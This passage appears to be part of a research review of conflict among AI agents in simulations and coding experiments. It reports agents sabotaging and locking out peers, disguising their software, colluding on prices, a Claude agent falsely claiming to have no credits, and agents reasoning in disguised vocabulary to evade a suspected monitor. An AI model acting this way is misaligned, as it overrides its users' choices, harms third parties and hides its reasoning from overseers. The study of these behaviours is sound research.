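In the games so far, agents can crowd each other out but can't attack anyone. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper that predates today's language models, describes the best-known experiment linking scarcity to attacks. In its game, Gathering, two agents move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a set delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to attack is to have the apples to oneself.

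The agents were neural networks trained with deep reinforcement learning for 40 million steps. They learned to fire often when apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they fired much less, because apples grew back faster than the agents could pick them. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later.

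Leibo and colleagues then paired agents from the peaceful settings with agents from the aggressive ones. Most of the pairings that posed a dilemma were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by attacking the other, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Agents could be motivated by greed, since removing a rival let them take all the apples, or by fear, since an agent that never fired could be removed again and again.

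Larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a second game in which two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. Greater capability therefore didn't make agents more aggressive in general. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Larger networks could learn the harder behaviour in each game.

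This is strong evidence that scarcity alone can produce hostile action, because the experimenters controlled how scarce the apples were and the agents had never read human text they could imitate. But these agents fired because training had rewarded the results of firing. A language model that enters such a situation for the first time has had no such training, so its response to scarcity depends on what it learned elsewhere.

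*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering and a related game, Cleanup, to test strategies written by language models. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. When language models have to compete to survive, the results vary. In Masumori and Ikegami's trials, GPT-4o agents running out of energy usually attacked, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy 83% of the time. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites one study in which survival pressure made agents in a debate compete too hard and do worse at the task, and another in which it led a simulated society to cooperate more.

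Adding competitors doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), agents play companies racing to develop AI. An unsafe step takes a company further than a safe one but raises the risk that the winner will lose everything. In races with three to five companies, some models responded differently from others, and unsafe choices didn't steadily rise or fall with the number of rivals. The models could often recite the rules while miscalculating the expected payoffs. An agent whose behaviour seems to follow its incentives may therefore not have worked out what they are.

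### Difference or advantage?

One experiment compares the effects of difference and advantage directly. In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues placed 50 agents running GPT-4o-mini in Sugarscape, a simulated landscape where agents must find sugar to survive. An agent can attack a neighbour, and the one with more sugar almost always wins. The winner takes the loser's sugar, and the loser dies.

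Each agent also has a "gene", a number between −1 and 1 that its offspring inherit with small changes. Agents read in their prompt that the more two agents' genes differ, the more aggressive they are towards each other. An agent can see its neighbours' genes but not how much sugar they have. If genetic difference mattered most, agents would attack neighbours whose genes were very different from their own.

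Agents were only slightly more likely to attack when their genes differed more from those of adjacent agents. Across 135 runs, the average gene difference was 0.645 when an agent attacked and 0.606 when it did something else, which explains about 0.06% of the variance in attack decisions. Attacks had a clearer relationship with sugar. Agents attacked in 0.8% of opportunities when they had slightly less sugar than their neighbour, 1.5% when they had much less and 2.6% when they had much more. They attacked in 1.41% of cases where an attack would have been worth more on average than collecting the best sugar in view, and in 1.03% of other cases.

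Attacks were so rare that almost any single factor would explain very little of the variance, so the 0.06% for gene difference doesn't show that difference was irrelevant or that incentive was decisive. By the same measure, whether an attack was worthwhile explains only about 0.03%. Attack rates are easier to compare. Agents with six or more others in view attacked in 6.0% of their decisions when the average gene difference was small and 12.3% when it was large, though the second figure comes from only 219 decisions. With one other agent in view, the rates were 8.6% and 9.6%. The balance of sugar therefore mattered more than the genes in most situations, but by less than the 0.06% suggests.

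It is also unclear how agents could respond to an advantage they couldn't see. Moroni and colleagues suggest that agents may estimate their neighbours' strength or learn from earlier fights. A simpler possibility is that they respond to their own sugar, which the prompt shows. Agents with a large advantage are usually rich and those with a large disadvantage are usually poor, so the same pattern would appear if agents attacked more when very rich or very poor.

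Agents attacked more often when food was scarce, in about 4–5% of decisions on the maps with the least sugar and 2–3% on those with the most. Even on the poorest maps, they mostly looked for food elsewhere, but they ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is unusually peaceful. In Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, it never attacked, even when there were no resources.

Agents attacked neighbours whose gene was close to −1 in 2.01% of opportunities, compared with 1.35% for neighbours whose gene was close to 1, regardless of the attacker's own gene. This odd result resembles a label effect, and Moroni and colleagues suggest that the model may associate negative numbers with threat.

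### Competing without fighting

Lee's cooperation budget gave each agent a separate allowance, so the agents had nothing to compete for. Anthropic tested competing agents in a pricing game with three to eight sellers. The sellers all paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. A seller in this kind of game can win customers by undercutting the others, but if all the sellers keep doing so, their profits disappear.

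The agents avoided this by colluding. When they had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Their interests conflicted, but they shared a larger one, and any harm would fall on customers outside the game.

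*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a similar tendency in two other games, one about sharing a network and one in which firms choose how much to produce. When the prompt covered several rounds and presented the game as one where everyone could gain, the agents tended to cooperate rather than each choosing its best response to the others. In the production game, firms that cooperate by limiting their output together are colluding.

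In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents managed jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

The agents in that queue were all trying to get their own jobs through, and nothing suggests that they wanted to stop anyone else's. But for an agent waiting there, the effect was much like a deliberate attack that floods a server with traffic, so counting blocked jobs wouldn't show whether the agents were hostile. A better test would be to give agents a separate queue of their own. Agents that only wanted their jobs done would stop flooding the shared one, while hostile agents might continue.

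The pricing agents may have coordinated better because they could see and respond to each competitor's prices. In a crowded queue, an agent mainly sees that its own request has failed, and asking more often is an obvious response. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, though its success would depend on the model and its instructions.

Shared incentives don't guarantee cooperation either. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information that their teammates held. They lost nothing by sharing their own, and their prompts included an instruction to maximise the group's success. Some of the eight models tested still withheld useful information, though they gained nothing by doing so.

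### Competition between teams

Sherif's boys became more loyal to their own group as they competed with the other. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) looked for the same effect in two teams of three agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompt calls the choices "action a" and "action b" to avoid suggesting which is better.

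In the first condition, there were no teams and each agent aimed for the highest personal score. In the second, agents played only against the rival team and aimed for the highest team score. In the third, they played against everyone and aimed for both. The table shows the share of cooperative choices.

| Model | No teams | Rival team only | Teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
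| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 agents cooperated most in the third condition, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates than with rivals. Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups encourages cooperation within them. Cogito didn't fit this pattern, and they suggest that it understood the game less well.

The instructions could explain the result without any rivalry. Two teammates earn 6 points for their team if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. An agent that wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with its teammates even if no other team exists. The experiment never gave agents a team goal without rivals, so it can't separate the effect of competition from that of the goal.

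Qwen3 and Phi-4 agents also cooperated more in the first round of a match, before they knew who their opponent was. But in the third condition, two of an agent's five opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown opponent made more sense than in the other conditions. Each condition had only five runs per model.

Competing agents can also sabotage rivals more often when they belong to a group. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates 50 agents that review each other's papers for ten rounds. Ten of the agents form two rings of five, whose members can favour each other's papers. Any reviewer can sabotage a rival's paper. In two versions of the game, ring members running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 75% and 80% of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% and 20% for reviewers outside the rings. The outsiders sabotaged about as often as reviewers did in a game without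 rings, so the increase came from the ring members.

Ring members want as many of their papers accepted as possible, which gives them a reason to sabotage rivals, so much of this sabotage could be the group's self-interest. When the experimenters tested this explanation, the difference between members and other reviewers shrank but didn't disappear, and members still sabotaged 39% of the time. Unlike Chen's agents, these reviewers could actively harm outsiders, and being in a ring made them much more likely to do it. But ring members can also do each other favours, so a ring is more than an arbitrary label. An experiment that gave some reviewers only a shared name, with no way to help each other, would show how much of the remaining sabotage comes from the label.

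## Incompatible instructions on the same system

In an experiment published in August 2026, agents attacked one another while doing ordinary programming jobs. Each agent had its own job, and the three jobs could not all succeed. The reviewers who sabotaged outsiders' papers knew they had rivals, but nobody had told these agents that any other agent existed. They also belonged to no group, competed for no prize and read nothing about a threat.

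### One backend, three languages

Anthropic put the backend of a web service (the program that runs on its server) on a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. It started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each copy to rewrite the Python backend in a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) and switch the service over to the new version. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

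The agents had different target languages, and unlike arbitrary labels, these determined what each agent would do to the others' work. The conflict resembles a shortage because the service can have only one live backend, but more hardware would not have solved it. Even with three finished backends on three machines, someone would still have to decide which one the service should use.

### How an accident becomes a fight

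Suppose the Rust agent installs its version and, half an hour later, finds a TypeScript version running instead. Its instructions don't explain this. An automatic process may have replaced the program, a colleague may have made a mistake, an intruder may have got in, or another agent may have different orders. Only the last explanation is true, but the agent has little evidence for it. Anthropic reports that all the models it tested quickly assumed the other agents were obstructing them on purpose.

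The agents then protected their own work and sabotaged the others'. They shut down one another's programs, wrote software to keep doing so automatically, and disguised some of that software, sometimes as another agent's work. Anthropic describes the attacks as increasingly aggressive. The conflict ended when one agent locked the others out, some agents gave up, or all three agreed to stop.

An agent that acts on such a suspicion can make it come true. The TypeScript agent meant no harm when it first replaced the Rust version, because it didn't know that anyone else was working there. But once the Rust agent retaliates, the TypeScript agent faces deliberate interference. Both agents then correctly believe that the other is obstructing them, but are mistaken about how the conflict began. All three agents are copies of one model, so if one is quick to retaliate, the other two probably are as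 well.

Hostile attribution bias is psychologists' term for a tendency to see bad intent in ambiguous acts. It is unclear whether these agents had this bias, which would mean they suspected others more often than the evidence justified. Measuring it would require episodes in which the interference had a harmless cause, such as a faulty restart, and Anthropic reports none. Anthropic quotes passages from the agents' reasoning, which are better evidence than the reasons Lee's agents gave after choosing an action, but it doesn't report how often or how soon agents inferred bad intent.

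### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes had not settled after four hours.

With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, most episodes either ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unresolved when time ran out. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the results.

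Agents that reached a truce had often worked out that the others had conflicting orders rather than hostile motives. They left messages in the shared code, apologised, removed their harmful software and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that it had "behaved badly" and that its peers had "behaved with integrity".

### Why capability did not simply reduce force

The 98% figure describes only how episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, an agent first won by locking the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, so agents can have a high truce rate and still take a good deal of hostile action.

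More capable agents can more easily work out what the others are trying to do, which helps them make peace, but they can also take control of a machine faster. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that revoking the others' access could harm "real colleagues". It still considered doing so, weighing that harm against "an infinite deploy war" that would make the service unusable.

For the same reason, an unsettled episode doesn't show that the agents held back. Three weak agents may fight for four hours because none manages to shut the others out.

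Anthropic attributes the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeatedly failing to consider the goals of others, and concludes that a model's willingness to cooperate is separate from its other abilities. Sonnet 5's second place supports this, because it made more truces than Mythos Preview despite belonging to a less capable line of models. But the models also differ in how Anthropic trained them, so comparing a handful of them can't isolate the effect of capability.

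The truce rate might also be lower in groups that mix different models. All three agents must agree to a truce, and each Mythos 5 agent was dealing with two copies of itself. Anthropic reports no episodes in which a Mythos 5 agent faced, for example, two Sonnet 4.6 agents that kept escalating.

### A contest for ownership

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest. Each agent submitted its version of the backend, and the agents measured each version's performance and kept the best one. In the example Anthropic describes, the Rust agent won, and the Go and TypeScript agents gave up the codebase gracefully.

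The Rust agent reasoned in private that Rust would probably win the contest, and it looked for measures that favoured Rust but that the other agents would accept as fair. It reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It had given up sabotage but was still pursuing the same instruction, and it described the contest as its best legitimate way to complete its task.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, argues that the delegation failed despite the truce, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for. Some loss was unavoidable, since at most one language could win, but the users had no say in which one. They might have preferred a slower program in a language their staff already knew, and a performance contest gives that no weight. In a truce where the agents stop and ask a human, the people who gave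 the instructions still make the choice. The 98% figure includes both kinds of truce, so it is a poor measure of how well the agents served their users.

Training agents to avoid such contests could cause other problems. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers want agents to keep to their assigned goal when other agents urge them to drop it, because agents that readily defer to a group can also collude. But an agent that holds to its goal too firmly may take extreme action against anything in its way. Agents in this experiment usually fought before the contest, and if the Go and TypeScript agents did so, they made both mistakes in turn.

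### Building a game together

Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a shared goal, which was to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web within twelve hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could use a forum and a shared code repository. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent chief executive. The prompt made little difference, and the games were consistently bad.

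To add code, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into the main version. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged. It also measured code sharing, which is roughly how much of an agent's work was in files that others had also written. If *w* is the share of a file that the agent wrote, its score is

code sharing = Σ *w*(1 − *w*) / Σ *w*

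summed over all files. An agent that writes half of each file it works on scores 0.5. One that writes the whole of one file and a tenth of another scores 0.09/1.1, or about 0.08. Small edits to other agents' files therefore hardly raise the score of an agent that mostly works alone.

With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, largely because they kept to their own files, so few changes conflicted. Only Sonnet 5 agents had a high merge rate and also shared a relatively large amount of code, although agents of every model shared little in absolute terms.

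Anthropic reports no sabotage in this experiment, even though the older models' work collided constantly. The shared goal may explain why no agent retaliated, but so may several other differences. These agents knew about one another, had a forum, and could see from a conflicting pull request that someone else had changed the same code. A collision also blocked a proposal instead of wiping out work that was already running.

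### Incompatible goals, ignorance or silence

The migration experiment has the same problem, because it shows that a combination of conditions leads to sabotage but not which of them are necessary. Its agents had incompatible instructions, no advance notice of each other and no dedicated way to communicate. Anthropic reports no comparison that changed only one of these conditions, for example by telling all three agents to use Rust, mentioning the other agents in the prompt, or adding a message channel.

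Some of the agents did communicate, by leaving messages in the shared code. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the researchers gave the agents both the conflicting tasks and full administrator rights on the shared machine, and that no agent could have locked the others out without those rights.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) did vary these conditions separately, but it measured whether the work succeeded rather than whether agents turned hostile. The researchers wrote 155 pairs of programming requests for the same code. In 70 complementary pairs, the two changes had to fit together, for example by using the same data format. In 85 contradictory pairs, both agents had to edit the same code in ways that clashed if simply combined. A careful programmer could still satisfy both requests, unlike with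 the orders to use Rust and Go.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final code met both requests. The open models are three models from other developers, and their results are averaged over two kinds of surrounding software. Opus 4.8 worked on a subset of the pairs.

| Condition | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open models | Complementary, Opus 4.8 | Complementary, open models |
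|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 60 | 86 | 72 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 19 | 57 | 53 |
| Two agents, each told of the other | 26 | 19 | 60 | 58 |
| Message channel | 20 | 24 | 63 | 66 |
| Message channel and the other's request | 56 | 48 | 83 | 71 |

Splitting the work between two agents lowered success more when the requests contradicted each other than when they were complementary. For Opus 4.8, success fell by 46 points on contradictory pairs and by 29 on complementary ones. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference for Opus 4.8 and little difference for most of the other models. Letting the agents message each other helped a little, but even agents that agreed on a sound design sometimes failed to carry it out, or each left the merging to the other.

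Success rose much more when each agent could also read the other's request, but in this condition Mediratta and colleagues also told the agents to solve both problems together. The improvement may therefore have come from the shared goal rather than from the information. If the information did help, and the same were true of the migration, telling the agents what the others had been told to do would prevent more trouble than just telling them "other agents are working here".

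In some of their runs, the agents took turns on the same files, and the second agent could sometimes see a history of the first one's edits. With the history, the share of handovers in which it overwrote the first agent's work rose from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that the second agent compared the edits with its own request and mistook them for failed attempts to carry it out. Without the history, agents sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the program and built on it.

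These agents inferred that another agent had made a mistake, while Anthropic's inferred obstruction. In both cases, the agents could see what another agent had done but not what it had been asked to do. The agents in the parallel runs had no chance to escalate, because each worked on its own copy and the software combined the results afterwards. Mediratta and colleagues therefore show that clashing requests and missing information each damage joint work, but they can't show which of the two makes agents attack.

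Separate objectives don't always lead to conflict when agents have to negotiate. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents with private deadlines and budgets shared one machine for running their programs and developed rules for who could use it.

### The maths problems that started a turf war

Anthropic says that behaviour in real-world deployment inspired the migration experiment, but doesn't identify the case. It is probably the one described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks published two months earlier. The report uses the same phrase, "turf wars", for behaviour that Anthropic found while monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.

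Many Mythos 5 agents were solving maths problems. The software sometimes started several of them in the same folder by accident, so they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. The agents began shutting one another down. They also disguised their programs and set up decoys to avoid being shut down.

The instructions in this case were compatible, since one agent solving a maths problem doesn't prevent another from solving one. If this case inspired Anthropic's experiment, it lacked the conflicting instructions that the experiment was built around, and such instructions aren't necessary for this kind of fight. The shared limit on requests did give the agents something to compete for, as in the job-queue experiment. The agents also didn't know why their programs kept dying, which may have mattered as much as the shortage.

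Some agents wrongly blamed an automatic safety filter, which they thought was reading their reasoning and stopping them when it found certain words. They therefore began to reason in a disguised vocabulary. A conflict between agents had led them to hide their reasoning from the people who supervise them, which could make the conflict harder to detect.

Anthropic observed this only once and calls such cases very rare. The case is evidence that agents can fight without incompatible instructions, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do. Neither can the migration experiment, because the researchers created the conflict in every episode. Anderson expects such conflicts to become more common as training makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, because smaller mistakes in a set-up could then trigger them, even among agents that are supposed to cooperate.

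Developers don't seem to test for this routinely. Apart from some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson found only one multi-agent evaluation in system cards, a simulated business competition. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists multi-agent tests under capabilities but no test of conflict.

### Other developers' models

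Nobody seems to have published a replication of the migration experiment with another developer's models. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested when an agent would damage a peer's work. Two copies of a model each had to get a software release through a series of automated jobs before a deadline. Each agent read which jobs were its own, but the system also let it cancel the other agent's jobs.

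Kanchi varied three things: whether an agent's reward depended on beating its peer, whether the prompt listed cancelling the peer's job as a possible action, and whether it also stated the consequences. With the competitive reward, an agent's score was

R = 50 + (own result − peer's result)/2

An agent got 0 if its own release failed with a result of 0 and its peer's succeeded with 100. If it wrecked the peer's release, it got 50 instead. The table shows how many of the 52 episodes involved an agent interfering with its peer's work.

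| Reward | Action against the peer | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with consequences | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with consequences | 18 | 52 | 48 |

Models from three developers therefore damaged a peer's work under some conditions, so this willingness isn't peculiar to Claude. The agents could cancel the peer's jobs in every condition, but they never did so unless the prompt listed the action. (GLM-5 often returned no text when the action wasn't listed, so its zeros there count for less.)

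Anthropic's agents, by contrast, came up with sabotage without any such list. This may be because their instructions were incompatible, whereas both of Kanchi's agents could in principle finish on time. But Kanchi's agents also knew about each other and who owned which jobs, and most of the models were different, so we can't identify the cause from this comparison either.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which are newer than any model in the migration experiment, interfered in none of 100 episodes, although interfering wasn't a listed action in at least 20 of them. Opus 5.5's result is harder to interpret because it sometimes seemed to realise it was in a test. GPT-6 Astra didn't interfere either, but Kanchi doesn't count this as restraint because the model returned no text in more than 90% of calls.

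When the two Claude models explained their refusals, they mostly cited harm or unfairness to the other agent, and less often that the work wasn't theirs. These reasons could also hold them back in a migration, where nobody has told the agents who owns what. But an agent that thinks it is under attack may not consider retaliation unfair, and Kanchi didn't test how these models respond to a peer that seems to have attacked first.

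## Conflict in open-ended agent societies

The agents in Anthropic's migration experiment had jobs that could not all succeed, but agents in an open-ended society have no set job. Each one gets a role, a memory and a long list of possible actions, then decides how to spend days or weeks among the others. Experimenters don't script the fights that break out, and researchers can use the logs to trace how they grew. The causes are harder to find because labels, past behaviour, threats and shortages may all be present at once.

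### The rules of Emergence World

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town for ten agents. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran the town with five populations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each controlled one population, and the fifth mixed the four models. Every town had the same roles, rules and starting resources, and each run lasted up to 15 days. The violent Grok and Gemini populations that Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe come from this study.

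Each agent loses energy constantly and dies when its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more in regular grant rounds, where the agents vote on who has achieved the most. It can also ask others for credits or steal up to ten at a time. Agents can propose laws, which pass if 70% of agents agree.

Punches, thefts and arson count as crimes, and agents read that these acts are illegal. Agents can file complaints at the police station, but the complaints have no effect, because Emergence AI wanted to see whether agents would follow rules that nobody enforced.

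The table combines the survival figures in the paper with the crime counts in Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post on the company's website.

| Population | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | How long the population lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 15 days |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 15 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 days |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | up to 7 days |

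The crime totals are misleading because the populations lasted for different lengths of time. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day. Deaths also affect the total for the mixed town, where crime rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but according to Emergence AI's post, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died.

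Fortune (2026) reported that Grok's simulation ended with 183 crimes and extinction, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the published logs that agents in the original towns apparently died from lack of energy rather than crime. Some died while they still had credits to recharge with. The Grok population may therefore have died out for much the same reason as the GPT-5-mini population, which hardly fought.

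The Claude town was peaceful and politically active. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and added 32 articles to the town's constitution. However, Akkil and colleagues checked messages against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 in which a Claude agent asked for a credit and falsely claimed to have none. No other town had as many, but the 18 messages came from only a few episodes, because a claim sent to five neighbours counts as five messages.

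### How the fighting started

In the Grok town, the first fight broke out within hours. Blackbox, an agent whose role was to gather secrets, punched Anchor, the "conflict mediator", and said "Pay for that." Anchor punched back at once. About an hour later, Flora, the town's "resource strategist", threatened Anchor and then stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora back. Five of the ten agents had committed a violation by the end of the first day.

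The Grok agents turned to crime in less than a day, so it is unlikely that the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports this popular explanation as the researchers' view, but the study did not compare short runs with long ones.

The prompts are a more likely influence. Every agent's prompt gives it a need called Influence, which it can satisfy by writing blog posts, getting proposals accepted or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions". The first two examples of these interactions are punching and intimidating, followed by a warning that physical violence is criminal. According to the arson tool's description, agents should use it only if their "character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which encourages them to think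 of themselves as characters in a story. Anchor's role is to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation.

All five populations read these instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why Gemini agents burned buildings and Claude agents didn't, but they may explain why any agents burned buildings at all. Kanchi's agents never cancelled a peer's job unless the prompt listed that action, and here the prompt listed the violent actions and gave a reason to use them. The models may have differed mainly in whether they treated the town as a game with villains or as a place with laws.

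Hyland-Wood and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a role can matter. They rebuilt the town from the published prompts and ran it with a newer Grok model. In one set of 26 runs, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes. Punishment had no visible effect on Anchor, and in its reasoning it treated being reported as further conflict rather than as a penalty.

Yet the same role produced little violence in the original mixed town. There, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only 3 of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown by agent, while Flora and Mira, who also ran on Gemini, committed 216. Neither a role that calls for conflict nor a particular model was enough to make an agent violent. Repeating the runs with only Anchor's role rewritten would show how much that role contributes to the violence. (The breakdown's total of 237 is also well below the 352 in Emergence AI's post, so the two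 either count different things or one of them is wrong.)

### Revenge in the mixed town

The mixed town produced the study's most quoted finding, that a peaceful agent can turn to crime when agents around it commit crimes. Kade, an agent running Claude, committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora carried out a long arson campaign. After Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent in that town committed no crimes.

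Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Emergence AI's post goes further and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation is a simpler explanation for Kade's behaviour. Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home, and if it had adopted the town's norms, it would probably have robbed or threatened others too. It had nothing to retaliate for in the Claude town. Chen's agents also singled out those who had wronged them.

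The evidence that law-abiding neighbours restrain violent models is weak too. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority held them back. However, the first figure covers all ten roles, while the second covers only the three roles Grok had in the mixed town, and neither Anchor nor Flora was among them. A fair comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. Akkil and colleagues also call the mixed population a "low-violation majority" when explaining Grok's restraint and a "high-violation majority" when praising the Claude agents, so almost any change in behaviour would fit their theory.

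Each agent's prompt named the model it ran on, but the list of residents did not name the other agents' models, so the mixed town also did not test whether agents were loyal to their own model family.

### Why one run per model is weak evidence

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their rebuilt town five times with the same rules, model and roles. The runs had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. In nine of the ten possible pairs of runs, one run had more than twice as many crimes as the other. A reader who saw only one of those nine pairs, and believed that the two runs came from different models, would probably conclude that one model was far more violent.

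The runs vary so much because agents respond to each other. One early punch can start a series of reprisals in a town that might otherwise have stayed quiet. Each town therefore counts as only one observation.

A single peaceful run is equally weak evidence. If a model's towns turn violent half the time, a single run will still be peaceful half the time, but the chance that five runs are all peaceful is about 3%. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' first study, three Grok towns without enforcement had 0, 4 and 33 crimes. Someone who saw only the town with no crimes might have called Grok peaceful, although most of that town's agents died.

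Akkil and colleagues ran each population several times and report that its general character stayed the same, so the gap between 0 crimes and 683 probably reflects a real difference between the models in this town. But they published only one run for each population, which they chose as representative, and they don't give the number of runs or the range of results, so we can't tell how large the difference usually is. They say the results are not a ranking of models. They also mostly used cheaper versions, so the GPT-5-mini town is a poor guide to OpenAI's larger models.

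### Organisations without sides

None of these fights was between groups. Hyland-Wood and colleagues came closer to testing group conflict in their last study, although they designed it to compare ways of enforcing rules. They randomly divided the ten agents into three organisations and let every agent see who belonged to which. In five of the runs, Anchor's organisation controlled the enforcement software and cheated. The software blocked crimes by the other two organisations but allowed crimes by members of Anchor's organisation and erased the evidence. It also punished innocent members of the other organisations 55 times based on false reports.

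Agents in the other organisations thus had a shared grievance against a clearly labelled group. They complained more on the second day than on the first, but they rarely tried to retaliate. They made 5 attempted attacks on members of the cheating organisation, compared with 6 when that organisation ran the software honestly, and nobody proposed removing any of its members.

Anchor committed all 71 crimes in these runs, and it did not take sides either. It committed 39 against the three other members of its own organisation, an average of 13 each, and 32 against the six outsiders, an average of about 5 each. An observer who saw only the crimes against outsiders might have concluded that one organisation was attacking the others.

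These runs are evidence that a visible label and unfair treatment don't always lead to hostility between groups, even when agents have violent actions available. The evidence is limited because the agents read that the software would refuse any crime, which gave them little reason to attempt one. The runs also lasted only two simulated days, and all the agents used the same model.

### TerraLingua: hunger, notes and territory

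Agents in Emergence World can survive by winning their peers' approval, but agents in TerraLingua, a simulated world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, have to find food. According to *TERRALINGUA* (2026), each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, each with 50 units of energy. The agents run on a DeepSeek model. They use energy at every step, die if it runs out, and live for at most 100 steps. They can give energy to a neighbour, take it by force, or spend it to produce offspring. They can also leave notes on the grid, which can remain after the agents that wrote them die.

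The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. In most versions, the agents had a standard set of personality traits plus dominance and honesty, which the researchers added because language models tend to cooperate by default.

To find groups, the software adds up how each pair of agents dealt with each other over the whole run:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Seeing each other | 0.1 |
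| Sending a message | 0.5 |
| Giving energy | 1 |
| Stealing energy | −1 |
| Exchanging a note | 5 |
| Being parent and child | 10 |

The researchers then remove the minus signs, so that conflict also counts as a social tie, and use an algorithm to pick out communities of closely linked agents. Two agents that keep robbing each other can therefore end up in the same community. Agents that never lived at the same time can too, if a chain of others links them. The communities show who dealt with whom, so they can't be read as rival camps.

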